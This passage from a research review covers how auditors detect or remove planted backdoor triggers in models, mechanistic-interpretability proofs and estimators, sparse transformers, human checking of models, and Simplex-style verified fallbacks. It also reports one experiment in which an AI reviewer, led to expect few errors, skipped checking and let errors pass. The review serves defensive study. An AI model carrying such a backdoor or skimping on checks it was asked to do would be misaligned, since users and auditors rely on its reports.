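The attacker's models got 82% to 87% of their own training examples right under the hard rule, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. The obstacle is computation, as it is for circuits, rather than the capacity of the rule family. The 16 weights take only 160 bits to write down, so the family of hard rules has a VC dimension of at most 160. With unlimited computing power, about 2,300 random examples would be enough to find, with 95% confidence, a rule that is at least 95% accurate.

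In another experiment, a text was a trigger if it contained all of k secret strings, with k from 1 to 10. Kaneko trained on 30, 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 or 10,000 examples and recorded the smallest number that brought the error to 5%. The attacker and the defender both needed more examples as k grew. The median numbers they needed were the same or one step apart, a factor of about three, and the attacker never needed more than the defender. The defender also came close to the attacker's accuracy on three published attacks, whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words.

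All these results assume that the defender already has representative examples of the trigger. Half of the number lists were triggers, so a random sample contained plenty of them, but a real attacker would choose something much rarer. Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't by itself provide such examples, and suggests that they could come from attempts to provoke bad behaviour or from investigations after an incident.

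Kaneko also tested a defender who had to find the triggers in the k-string experiment. This defender used an existing search method to look for inputs likely to produce the attacker's phrase, and took the labels from the backdoored model's own responses. For one or two strings, this defender needed no more examples than one with correct labels. For three to eight strings, it needed about one step more. With nine strings, some runs failed to reach the target within 10,000 examples, and with ten, most did. This defender still had a large advantage over an auditor who doesn't know what the misbehaviour looks like, because the search started from the exact phrase that the backdoor produces.

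Someone who trains a model on suspect data may be able to guard against a trigger without finding it. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) proves that a learner who knows which changes to an input could act as triggers can either train a model that withstands them or recognise that the data are corrupt. The number of examples needed grows in proportion to a VC dimension, so low capacity helps here too. But the learner must find the model that makes the fewest errors under the worst of those changes, which can be computationally hard.

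### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In Goldwasser and colleagues' approach, the defender uses the suspect model's answers on random inputs to build replacement answers that hardly depend on what the attacker did. They compare this to washing one's hands, which removes germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none.

Suppose borrowers' true risk scores are close to a weighted sum of their features, and the suspect model predicts these scores accurately for nearly everyone. The supplier may have tampered with the model's score for one applicant, so the defender estimates that score from two other applicants whose features lie on a straight line with the first applicant's. If the model scores them 10 and 12, and they are 3 and 4 units away in the same direction, the score rises by 2 per unit, so the first applicant's score should be about 4. The sampling method ensures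 that each of the two is individually a random member of the population, so the model's score for each is probably right. The defender repeats this with other pairs and takes the median of the estimates.

The defender needs no labelled examples, and the number of queries doesn't depend on the number of features. Training a new linear model would take a number of examples at least proportional to the number of features. However, the method amplifies small errors. If the model's answers had each been off by 0.1, at 10.1 and 11.9, the result would have been 4.7 instead of 4. With 20 features, the basic method needs the model's ordinary errors to be 400 times smaller than the error allowed in the result. The same idea works for polynomials, but the errors can grow much faster.

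When the inputs are answers to yes-or-no questions, Goldwasser and colleagues use Fourier coefficients, as Ajarra and colleagues do in their audit method. They assume that all combinations of answers are equally common and that the true outcomes closely follow a rule whose coefficients are all either zero or fairly large. Such rules include shallow decision trees and rules that depend on only a few questions. The defender queries the suspect model to find which coefficients are large, then estimates their values from fresh labelled data. Any sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of coefficients, so the attacker has almost no influence over the replacement model.

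Unlike in Christiano and colleagues' game, the attacker may choose the trigger but not the population. The defence also depends on the simplicity of the true outcomes rather than of the model, so the defender can clean up a huge neural network as easily as a scorecard. If the outcomes follow no pattern, the model's answers on some inputs don't help predict the right answers on others, and removing a backdoor takes about as many examples as training a new model.

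The accuracy requirement also limits where the Fourier method works. If the true outcomes follow a decision tree of depth at most three, the guarantee requires the suspect model to be wrong in no more than about 0.04% of cases. The outcomes must match the tree just as closely, and loan defaults are rarely that predictable.

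## Explaining how a network computes its answer

An auditor who knew how a network computes its answers could predict its behavior on untested inputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability seek this knowledge by working backwards from a trained network's weights to an algorithm that a person can follow. This might take less work for a small network, or for one with few connections, but to find out, researchers need a way to tell when an explanation is good enough, because a plausible explanation can still be wrong. A demanding test is whether the explanation allows a shorter proof about the network's accuracy.

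### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Their transformer has one layer and about 8,300 weights, and its task is to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. They trained 151 copies from different random starting weights, which got 99.92% of inputs right on average.

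All the copies use nearly the same method. A transformer calculates how much attention to give each item in its input, and here a number gets about 3.4 times as much attention for each increase of 1. The network then outputs the number that gets the most attention. If the input is 35, 35, 35 and 36, the 36 gets about 53% of the attention, more than the three 35s together, so the network answers 36.

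This explanation leaves out some small effects, such as the order of the numbers, and a proof has to allow for them. Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument. The program calculates a number from a network's weights, and the argument shows that, for any network with this design, the number can't exceed that network's accuracy. The argument is short, so the proof's length is essentially the number of operations the program performs.

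The longest proof does not use the explanation and runs the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs. A much shorter one uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average, which means that the network scores a given wrong answer above the right one or below it depending on the sign of a sum with one term for each input number. Suppose the input is 12, 30, 57 and 41. If the network is right when a second 30 replaces the 12, and also when a second 12 replaces the 30, it must be right on the original input, because one of the two replacements makes the sum at least as unfavourable. The shorter proof therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers.

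Even shorter proofs use the whole explanation and avoid checking every combination of three numbers, but they have to find the worst case for different parts of the network separately. As with interval bounds, this makes the result less precise, because there may be no input that produces all the worst cases at once. Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving most of one part's effect into the calculation for the other before looking for the worst case.

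| Proof | Operations | Values left unexplained | Accuracy proved (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every input | about 140 trillion | about 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Whole explanation | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Whole explanation, worst cases simply added | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 34.9% |

The first step down the table makes the proof about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The second makes it only 16 times shorter and loses 25 points. With 50,000 possible words in place of 64 numbers, the second step would make the proof more than 10,000 times shorter, because the proof's length would grow with the square of the number of possible inputs per position instead of the cube.

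A short proof can also establish more accuracy when the explanation fits the network better. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better bounds for the networks whose attention depended most purely on the size of the numbers. The bound can therefore be used to grade the explanation, which is useful because researchers disagree about explanations. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) cite two explanations of the same network that looked valid but contradicted each other. They compared four interpretability methods against standards from the philosophy of science and judged compact proofs a promising approach.

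### Errors that add up

The main obstacle was that small unexplained effects accumulated. The network's attention comes from multiplying four matrices (tables of weights). Their product has one dominant pattern, about 620 times stronger than the next, so replacing the product with that pattern loses little. The program could reduce the work of multiplying by simplifying each matrix first. But if the proof then assumes that the leftover errors combine in the most harmful way, the calculated worst-case error is orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof establishes almost nothing.

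The error in a sum can be much larger in the worst case than in the typical case. If each of 10,000 terms may be off by 0.01, the total may be off by 100. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the total is typically off by about 1. Gross and colleagues, whose network has only one layer, suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest that future work might accept arguments about the typical case instead of strict proofs.

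The work of finding a proof can at least be reused. Gross and colleagues developed their explanation on one network, and the same proof strategies worked on the other 150. However, the transformer lacks the layers of ReLU-like units that ordinary language models also contain, and every attempt to find a shorter proof for one part of it failed.

### Estimates that have to compete with sampling

The Alignment Research Center studies arguments about the typical case. Its *Competing with sampling* sets out the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that a network's average behaviour can always be estimated "mechanistically", by deduction from its structure, at least as accurately as by random sampling with the same amount of computation. The estimator may need advice about how the network came to have its structure.

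Understanding how a network computes its answer helps little in estimating ordinary error rates, but it helps a great deal in estimating the rates of rare failures. Suppose a network fails only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. An auditor would need to test about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see a single failure. An auditor who knows the three conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million inputs and multiply the estimates, which takes about three million inputs in total.

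In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters in *AlgZoo* and asked other researchers to explain them. The centre has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second largest. Their units are ReLUs, and after each number every unit computes a new value from that number and the units' previous values.

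| Numbers in the list | Units | Parameters | Accuracy | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 99.99% | Complete |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | More or less complete |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | Partial |

With two numbers, x₀ and x₁, the network only has to pick the smaller. The difference between its scores for the two positions is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are positive and take different values in six regions of the plane. In four of the regions, checking which of a₀ and a₁ is larger is enough to show that the answer is always right. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ agree to within about one part in 2,048, so the network errs only if x₀ and x₁ are almost equal. The errors occupy about 1/(2π × 2,048) of the plane, or one case in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Estimating the error rate this precisely by sampling would take tens of thousands of runs.

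The centre also has a stricter standard for a complete explanation, based on how many bits of coincidence the explanation has to check in the weights. Here the total is 40 bits: 14 for the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 for the comparisons in four regions and 22 for the near-equality in the other two. The explanation counts as complete if training applied at least 40 bits of selection to the weights, which is plausible for the network with 10 parameters.

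Going through regions one by one stops working as networks get deeper. The 432-parameter network updates 16 units ten times, so there are up to 2¹⁶⁰ combinations of units on and off. The researchers looked for patterns instead and worked out what five of the units do. One stores the largest number so far, ignoring the latest, and others store the largest number with one entry left out. They used this idea to build by hand a 22-unit network that is 99% accurate. But most of the trained network's other 11 units are densely connected, and the approximations become less accurate for more complicated units. The centre would consider it a major breakthrough to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

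Sampling about 1,700 random lists is enough to measure the network's accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence. Each list takes about 2,900 multiplications, so the whole test takes about five million, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. Having few parameters makes the network fast to run but not easy to explain. The transformer that finds the largest of four numbers has 19 times as many parameters but a much simpler explanation.

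Readers have since made some progress on the challenge. One found that the behaviour of four units follows almost entirely from the largest number so far, the second largest so far and how long ago the largest appeared. Another found that the network is always right when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero, so its mistakes must come from interference by the smaller numbers. These findings rest partly on watching the network run, but the challenge is to deduce an estimate from the weights.

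### Random weights are easier than trained ones

A network with far more weights can be easier to analyse if it hasn't been trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied ReLU networks with random weights and inputs drawn from a bell curve. They estimated each network's average output without running it on any inputs.

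The method tracks how values are distributed over the whole population of inputs as they pass through the network. In a wide layer, each unit adds up many small contributions, so its sum roughly follows a bell curve. If the curve has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the unit's average output after the ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Units share inputs, so the method also tracks how they vary together. For more accuracy, it adds higher-order statistics of three or four units at a time, which measure how the joint distribution departs from a bell curve.

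On networks with 256 units per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers (about 330,000 weights), they were 10 to 100 times as efficient. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling.

Wu and colleagues proved that the advantage over sampling grows in proportion to width when depth is fixed and errors are small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, and the tests on ReLU networks agree with its predictions about width. These networks therefore get easier to analyse with more units per layer but harder with more layers, even though both changes add weights.

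The method also works well for rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, using about as much computation as 5,695 random runs. An auditor would most likely see no such event in that many random runs.

Deeper networks remain difficult. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improving on these methods. Phase 1 used random networks with 32 layers. One entry, described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026), scored 4.2 times better than the sampling baseline. But it still ran each network on a set of inputs, chosen for their even spread and without regard to the weights. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* set the final round at 16 layers of 1,024 units, with entries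 due by 17 October 2026.

The possible gain is also limited. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) conjectured that a mechanistic estimate can always beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. In December 2026 they reported a counterexample found by an internal OpenAI model. The weaker principle, that such an estimate can always at least match sampling, is still open.

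Trained networks are the ones auditors care about, and the contest's host, AIcrowd, calls analysing them "remarkably hard". Training builds structure into the weights, and a method that treats them as random misses it. The Alignment Research Center hopes to record this structure as it forms during training, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that estimate. Wu and colleagues also expect that analysing trained networks will require access to the training history. If so, even an auditor with full access to the finished weights would need training records from the owner.

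### Training with most of the weights at zero

Owners could instead train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models for Python code. In an ordinary, or dense, network, nearly every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and one unit often takes part in many unrelated calculations. If each unit has only a few connections, the network is less able to spread one concept over many units.

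After every training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets all the others to zero. It starts with a dense network and gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A weight set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough to keep.

To measure how easy the models are to explain, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks. In each, the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units and connections, called a circuit, that can still do the task when every other unit is frozen at its average value. Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged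 performance on the task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One unit detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. At the end of the string, an attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type.

A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. From this explanation, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes on long lists. Two opening brackets among 10 symbols give an average of 0.2, but among 100 symbols they give only 0.02, so a nested list looks like a flat one. The model did fail on long nested lists, a fault that the original test examples had not revealed. Dense models of similar ability failed on them too.

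### The price of small circuits

At a fixed total size, making a model sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and predicts better. It has more possible positions for connections and fewer connections per unit. This larger model is easier to understand even though it is less simple in two senses. It has more capacity, and it takes more bits to describe because the description must specify which weights are nonzero.

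Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors work fastest on full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. The training method also leaves many units permanently inactive. Gao and colleagues see room for improvement, but they doubt that sparse models will ever approach the efficiency of dense ones or match the most capable systems. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They hope instead for a series of readable models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020.

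Researchers have also tried using a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activity in each layer of one model into activity in the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on predicting a colon or a new line. The results are preliminary, but this method could let an owner keep using the efficient dense model and pay for a sparse one only for the audit.

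### From one circuit to the whole model

A circuit explains one task, on inputs that someone chose in advance. The four main components of the string-closing circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network. The circuit uses nine, and the other 32 may matter in other contexts. In the bracket circuit, the six main channels have 283 connections, and Gao and colleagues consider the circuit hard to trace without examples of the task, which an auditor looking for a backdoor does not have. Gao and colleagues also spent about a day of a researcher's time on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple.

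In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started from single weights instead of tasks. They set one weight to zero, recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short programs describing those places. A good description has to cover most of the weight's effect.

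Suppose removing a weight raises the model's average prediction error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the description applies lowers the error by 0.008, the description recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else lowers the error by 0.001, 10% of the effect lies outside the description. The score is the smaller of 80% and 100% − 10%, so this description scores 80%. That is above the 75% threshold, so the description passes if it applies to no more than half of the text. The strictest version of the test requires a reliably high average score on ten samples of text that were not used to write the description.

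| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass the strictest test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, short stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages leave out the weights at zero, which need no explanation. Sparse training helps, and about a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models pass the strictest test, but 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model fail it. Some of those have almost no effect on predictions, but an auditor can't assume they are harmless on rare inputs missing from the text samples.

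A description that passes the test specifies when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the answer. The test also doesn't show how weights work together, which an auditor would have to know to predict the model's behaviour on a new input. Both are harder to work out in larger models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability, warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They list scalability and incompleteness among the open problems, and say it is unclear whether current methods are adequate for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that have no simple description, in which case even a very sparse network would take a lot of work to explain.

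## Whether people check simple models better

Gao and colleagues spent about a day of a researcher's time explaining each of three small circuits, but a loan officer can read a ten-question scorecard in a minute. Many people conclude that the scorecard is safer because people will check it. That argument depends on four claims about human behaviour:

1. People can follow how a simple model reaches its output.
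2. People who can follow a model notice when it is wrong.
3. People who are able to check a model actually do so.
4. When people catch a mistake, the final decision improves.

Experiments support the first claim for very small models. The evidence for the other claims is much weaker, and some evidence is against them.

### Working out the output by hand

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. No type of model is always simulatable. A linear model with thousands of inputs can take longer to work through than a compact neural network. A tree with 1,048,576 leaves is too big to take in, but working out its decision on one applicant takes only 20 tests. Researchers who want simulatable trees therefore limit their depth, as in *Interpretable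 ML Under the Microscope* (2026).

Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, asked 1,000 people online to run three small models by hand: a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a tiny neural network. Each model had two to five inputs. Participants followed the tree on a diagram and filled in a form that spelled out each sum for the other two. They then predicted what the model would output if one input changed slightly, without redoing the form. Guessing would be right half the time on each question. The table covers the 930 people who passed an attention check and said they had tried.

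| Model | Right on the original input | Right after the change | Right both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Participants did best with the tree, then the regression, then the network, as advocates of simple models would expect, but the scores were low. If everyone who couldn't do the calculation guessed, about 54% of participants worked out the answer for the tree, 27% for the regression and 20% for the network. Professional auditors would presumably do better than online workers earning $3.50, some of whom may not have understood the arithmetic.

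Slack and colleagues also counted the operations each model performs on an input. In their example, a tree takes 17 operations to reach a leaf five tests deep and 32 to reach one ten tests deep. People took longer when there were more operations, and some spent over half an hour on a neural network. Trees were the only models for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. People consistently failed on the largest networks, which took more than 100 operations, but no other model in the experiment was that large, so the cause could be the size or the type of model. The lender's network is far larger, with 50 million weights. At one multiplication per second, a person would need more than a year and a half, without sleep, to work out a single decision.

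How a model is written matters as well as its length. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) recruited 900 people for six experiments and analysed the responses of the 367 who passed the practice questions and stayed on task. Participants applied invented rules about which foods or medicines suit an alien, so they couldn't rely on prior knowledge. Each extra line of rules added about one second to their response time, although this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two settings. Each new concept (a named combination of conditions that other rules refer to) added about six seconds. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out each combination in place instead of naming it and referring back to it.

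None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, so any extra difficulty probably made them slower rather than less accurate. An auditor who has enough time may therefore take longer to check a somewhat longer rule list without making more mistakes.

Explaining a complex model can also make it easier to predict. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), which draws on more than 2,100 responses, reports that LIME explanations helped people predict a model's output on tables of data. But text that is easy to read can mislead. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), 80 people read an AI model's written reasoning and tried to identify what its steps depended on. Most did only slightly better than chance, and nobody got more than half the answers right.

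### Noticing a wrong output

Lage and colleagues' "verification" task only required people to check whether a recommendation followed from the rules, so they could get every answer right without knowing whether the rules were any good. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people notice when a model is wrong, in four experiments with 3,800 participants.

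Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two features or eight, and both versions gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments. The two-feature formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000.

Seeing this short formula made people much better at guessing the model's predictions. In the first experiment, the published statistics imply that they did about 0.9 standard deviations better than the other groups. People who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than those who saw no formula.

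The test for noticing mistakes was an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000, or about 1.5 million dollars. That is far too much, because the formula adds value for extra bathrooms even when there is only one bedroom. People who could see the formula had the information to spot this, yet they stayed closer to the model's price than people who couldn't see it. The gap was small, at roughly 37,000 dollars or 0.2 standard deviations, and was about 0.3 standard deviations in a second experiment that scaled prices down to typical American levels.

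In the third experiment, people wrote down their own estimate before they saw the model, and there was no significant gap. The gap returned in the fourth, at about 0.4 standard deviations, except among people warned that the apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the formula distracted people from the apartment itself.

The participants were members of the public using one linear model, and the harm didn't appear in every case. On a less odd apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who saw the formula moved about as far from the model's price as those who didn't. But seeing the formula didn't help people correct the model's large mistakes in any of the four experiments. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) reports a slightly more favourable result for forecasts of bicycle demand. People who could see how the model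 worked had an average error of 108.75, compared with 115.90 for the rest, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Judging the whole model

None of these experiments tested the decision an auditor usually has to make, which is whether anyone should use the model at all. For that decision, the case for readable models rests on examples. For example, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found the bathroom flaw by looking at their own formula, and used the flaw to design the test apartments.

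In a more serious example, Lipton describes a medical model, studied by Caruana and co-authors, that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because doctors treated those patients more aggressively. But a hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have given them less of the care that was protecting them. A doctor who reads "asthma lowers the risk" can see the problem at once, but measuring the error rate on old records would not have revealed it. The people who found these two flaws were experts with a reason to look, and nobody knows how many similar flaws such readers miss.

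AI systems can now find some of these flaws without seeing inside the model. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained models on records from a large stroke trial and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. Some flaws reversed the effect of a known risk factor, and others lowered the predicted risk for one group of patients or added a sudden jump. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, audited each copy three times using only queries, typically in about 16 minutes. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 audits. All three misses were on the same logistic regression, the simplest type of model in the study, probably because its flaw was the smallest of the reversals.

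People would still have to sort through the results. Of 1,089 reported problems that Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance, though most of those were real features of the model that were too small to count. How many problems the AI reported depended heavily on the type of model:

| Type of model | Reported problems per audit |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 1.5 |
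| Neural network | 4.1 |
| Boosted trees | 19.0 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 22.5 |

An explainable boosting machine adds up one curve per input and a few curves for pairs of inputs, so people can plot it and read it. But its curves rise and fall in steps, and the AI reported many of these steps as faults. As a result, it left a reviewer more than five times as much sorting as the neural network did. The planted flaw came first on the list in 68 of the 69 successful audits, which would save the reviewer much of that work. But Liu and Yang had told the AI which three kinds of flaw to report, and a simple script written to look for those kinds found all 24 flaws. It is still unknown how well the AI would find a kind of flaw it had not been told to report.

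### Reviewers with AI assistance

AI can also help people check. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases against seven legal requirements. Some worked alone, and others had an AI assistant that recommended an answer and quoted the relevant lines of the case file. The assisted students were 26% faster and, on average across the requirements, 5.3 percentage points more accurate. The assistant helped most when students had to search many pages of evidence for the answer. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that students working alone avoided.

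How accurately people check an AI's work depends heavily on what the AI assistant shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people fact-checking AI-written sentences, focusing on 280 about which an AI fact-checker was unsure. People working alone were right 69.3% of the time, and those who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time. This evidence helped when the AI's own verdict was correct and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, compared with 71% for people working alone, but made people significantly less accurate than those working alone when the AI was wrong. Once reviewers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered their accuracy.

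*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern on questions that were hard for an AI. Showing people the AI's two most likely answers, with explanations, raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the AI's own 37.7%. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points where the AI was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points where it was wrong. Most of the gain therefore came from accepting correct answers rather than catching wrong ones.

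The assistants in these studies were large language models that nobody could work through by hand, but they still improved people's checking when they pointed to evidence that a person could quickly compare with the original. So an auditor can get that benefit without a readable model.

### Whether anyone looks

Participants in these experiments were there to examine what the researchers showed them, whereas people at work have other things to do. At the Los Angeles court where the debt cases came from, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case to check more than a dozen requirements. In a random sample of 92 requests, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, but the court had granted all 92. Any lawyer could have read those files, but that was not enough to ensure the staff caught the defects, whether they overlooked them or never reached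 the relevant pages.

Expecting few errors may also discourage checking. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI model reviewed drafts. When the model was led to believe that 3% of drafts had errors, although the true figure was 30%, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews. When it knew the true figure, it looked something up every time. Across the whole experiment, it corrected the error in all 20 reviews where it looked up a line that exposed the error. All 16 errors that got through were in reviews where it hadn't looked up such a line. If people behave the same way, a simple model's reputation for safety could lead them to check it less.

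### From a caught mistake to a better decision

Overruling a model helps only if people do it in the right cases. In the first two experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, participants would have been more accurate on ordinary apartments if they had accepted the model's predictions. But on the apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model came closer to the true price than people who had one. A warning about unusual inputs draws attention to the cases where people can help, and it works just as well with a model whose formula they can't see.

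Another option is to send people only the cases where the AI's confidence is low. Jain and colleagues used the AI's answers when its confidence was high and gave the remaining sentences to people who had its evidence. Together they were right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. This works only if the AI's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy. Xu and colleagues divided a wider range of questions between an AI and unaided people in a similar way, and accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points. This was partly because the AI's confidence was about as high for its wrong answers as for its right ones.

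## A simple verified component around a complex one

Reading a model closely often doesn't reveal its mistakes, so some engineers leave the complex model as it is and build a small, verified component around it. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. Suppose an engineer has proved that a slow sorting program works but can't prove anything about a faster one. They let the fast program swap items in a list but not add, delete or change them. When it finishes, a verified checker goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead.

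For a million items, the check takes about a million comparisons, while the slow program (a bubble sort) may need 500 billion. The list always comes out sorted, no matter who wrote the fast program, and usually comes out quickly.

### Handing over in time

A car's controller is harder to check this way, because nobody can tell from a single steering or acceleration command whether it was the right one. The Simplex architecture, which Sha described in a 2001 paper, instead checks whether the car could still reach safety after carrying out the command. It has a complex controller that normally drives, a simple verified controller, and a switch that chooses between them. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. The switch has to hand control to the simple controller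 before the car leaves the recoverable states.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The simple controller can only brake, at 5 m/s², and the brakes take half a second to respond. With speed v, reaction time t and deceleration a, the car needs

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a} = 20 \times 0.5 + \frac{400}{10} = 50 \text{ metres}$$

to stop. The switch checks the distance ten times a second, so it also has to allow for whatever the complex controller might do before the next check. At worst, the car accelerates as hard as it can, say at 2 m/s². It then covers 2 metres and reaches 20.2 m/s, and stopping from that speed takes 50.9 metres. The switch therefore has to hand over once the obstacle is less than about 53 metres away.

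The proof that the car stops in time uses only these few numbers. The complex controller could be a neural network with 50 million weights, retrained every night, and the proof would still hold because it already allows for the worst the controller can do.

### When verifying the small parts is enough

The argument depends on four premises: someone can define the dangerous states, the sensors report them correctly, a safe fallback exists, and the switch acts in time. If the distance sensor in the car example reads 5 metres too high, the car hits the obstacle at 16 km/h. If the road is wet and the brakes slow the car at only 2.5 m/s², it hits the obstacle at 49 km/h.

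| Premise | Aircraft near the ground | Pump for painkillers | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definable danger | Flying into terrain | Too much drug, though the safe amount varies between patients | Clear for deleting files, unclear for misleading a user |
| Correct sensors | Altitude, speed and a terrain map | The pump records doses but may not measure breathing | The computer records each action but not its effects elsewhere |
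| Safe fallback | A preset manoeuvre | Stopping the pump | Refusing the action, unless stopping halfway does harm |
| Timely switch | Needs a few seconds' warning | Drug already in the body keeps working | Possible if each action waits for a check |

Aircraft fit the premises of this approach best. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes Auto GCAS, a system that prevents collisions with the ground and whose fallback is a preset roll and pull. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as another example. Its normal flight controller is complex, but its secondary controller uses control laws that Boeing developed for the 747 and that airlines had relied on for over 25 years. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

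Sha's medical example is a pump that gives a patient more morphine at the press of a button. The patient is the component that nobody can verify. A simple counter can enforce a limit of, say, 6 milligrams an hour, but a frail patient may stop breathing at a lower dose. Stopping the pump is a safe fallback for a painkiller, but stopping a drug that keeps up a patient's blood pressure could be fatal, so a pump for that drug would need a different fallback.

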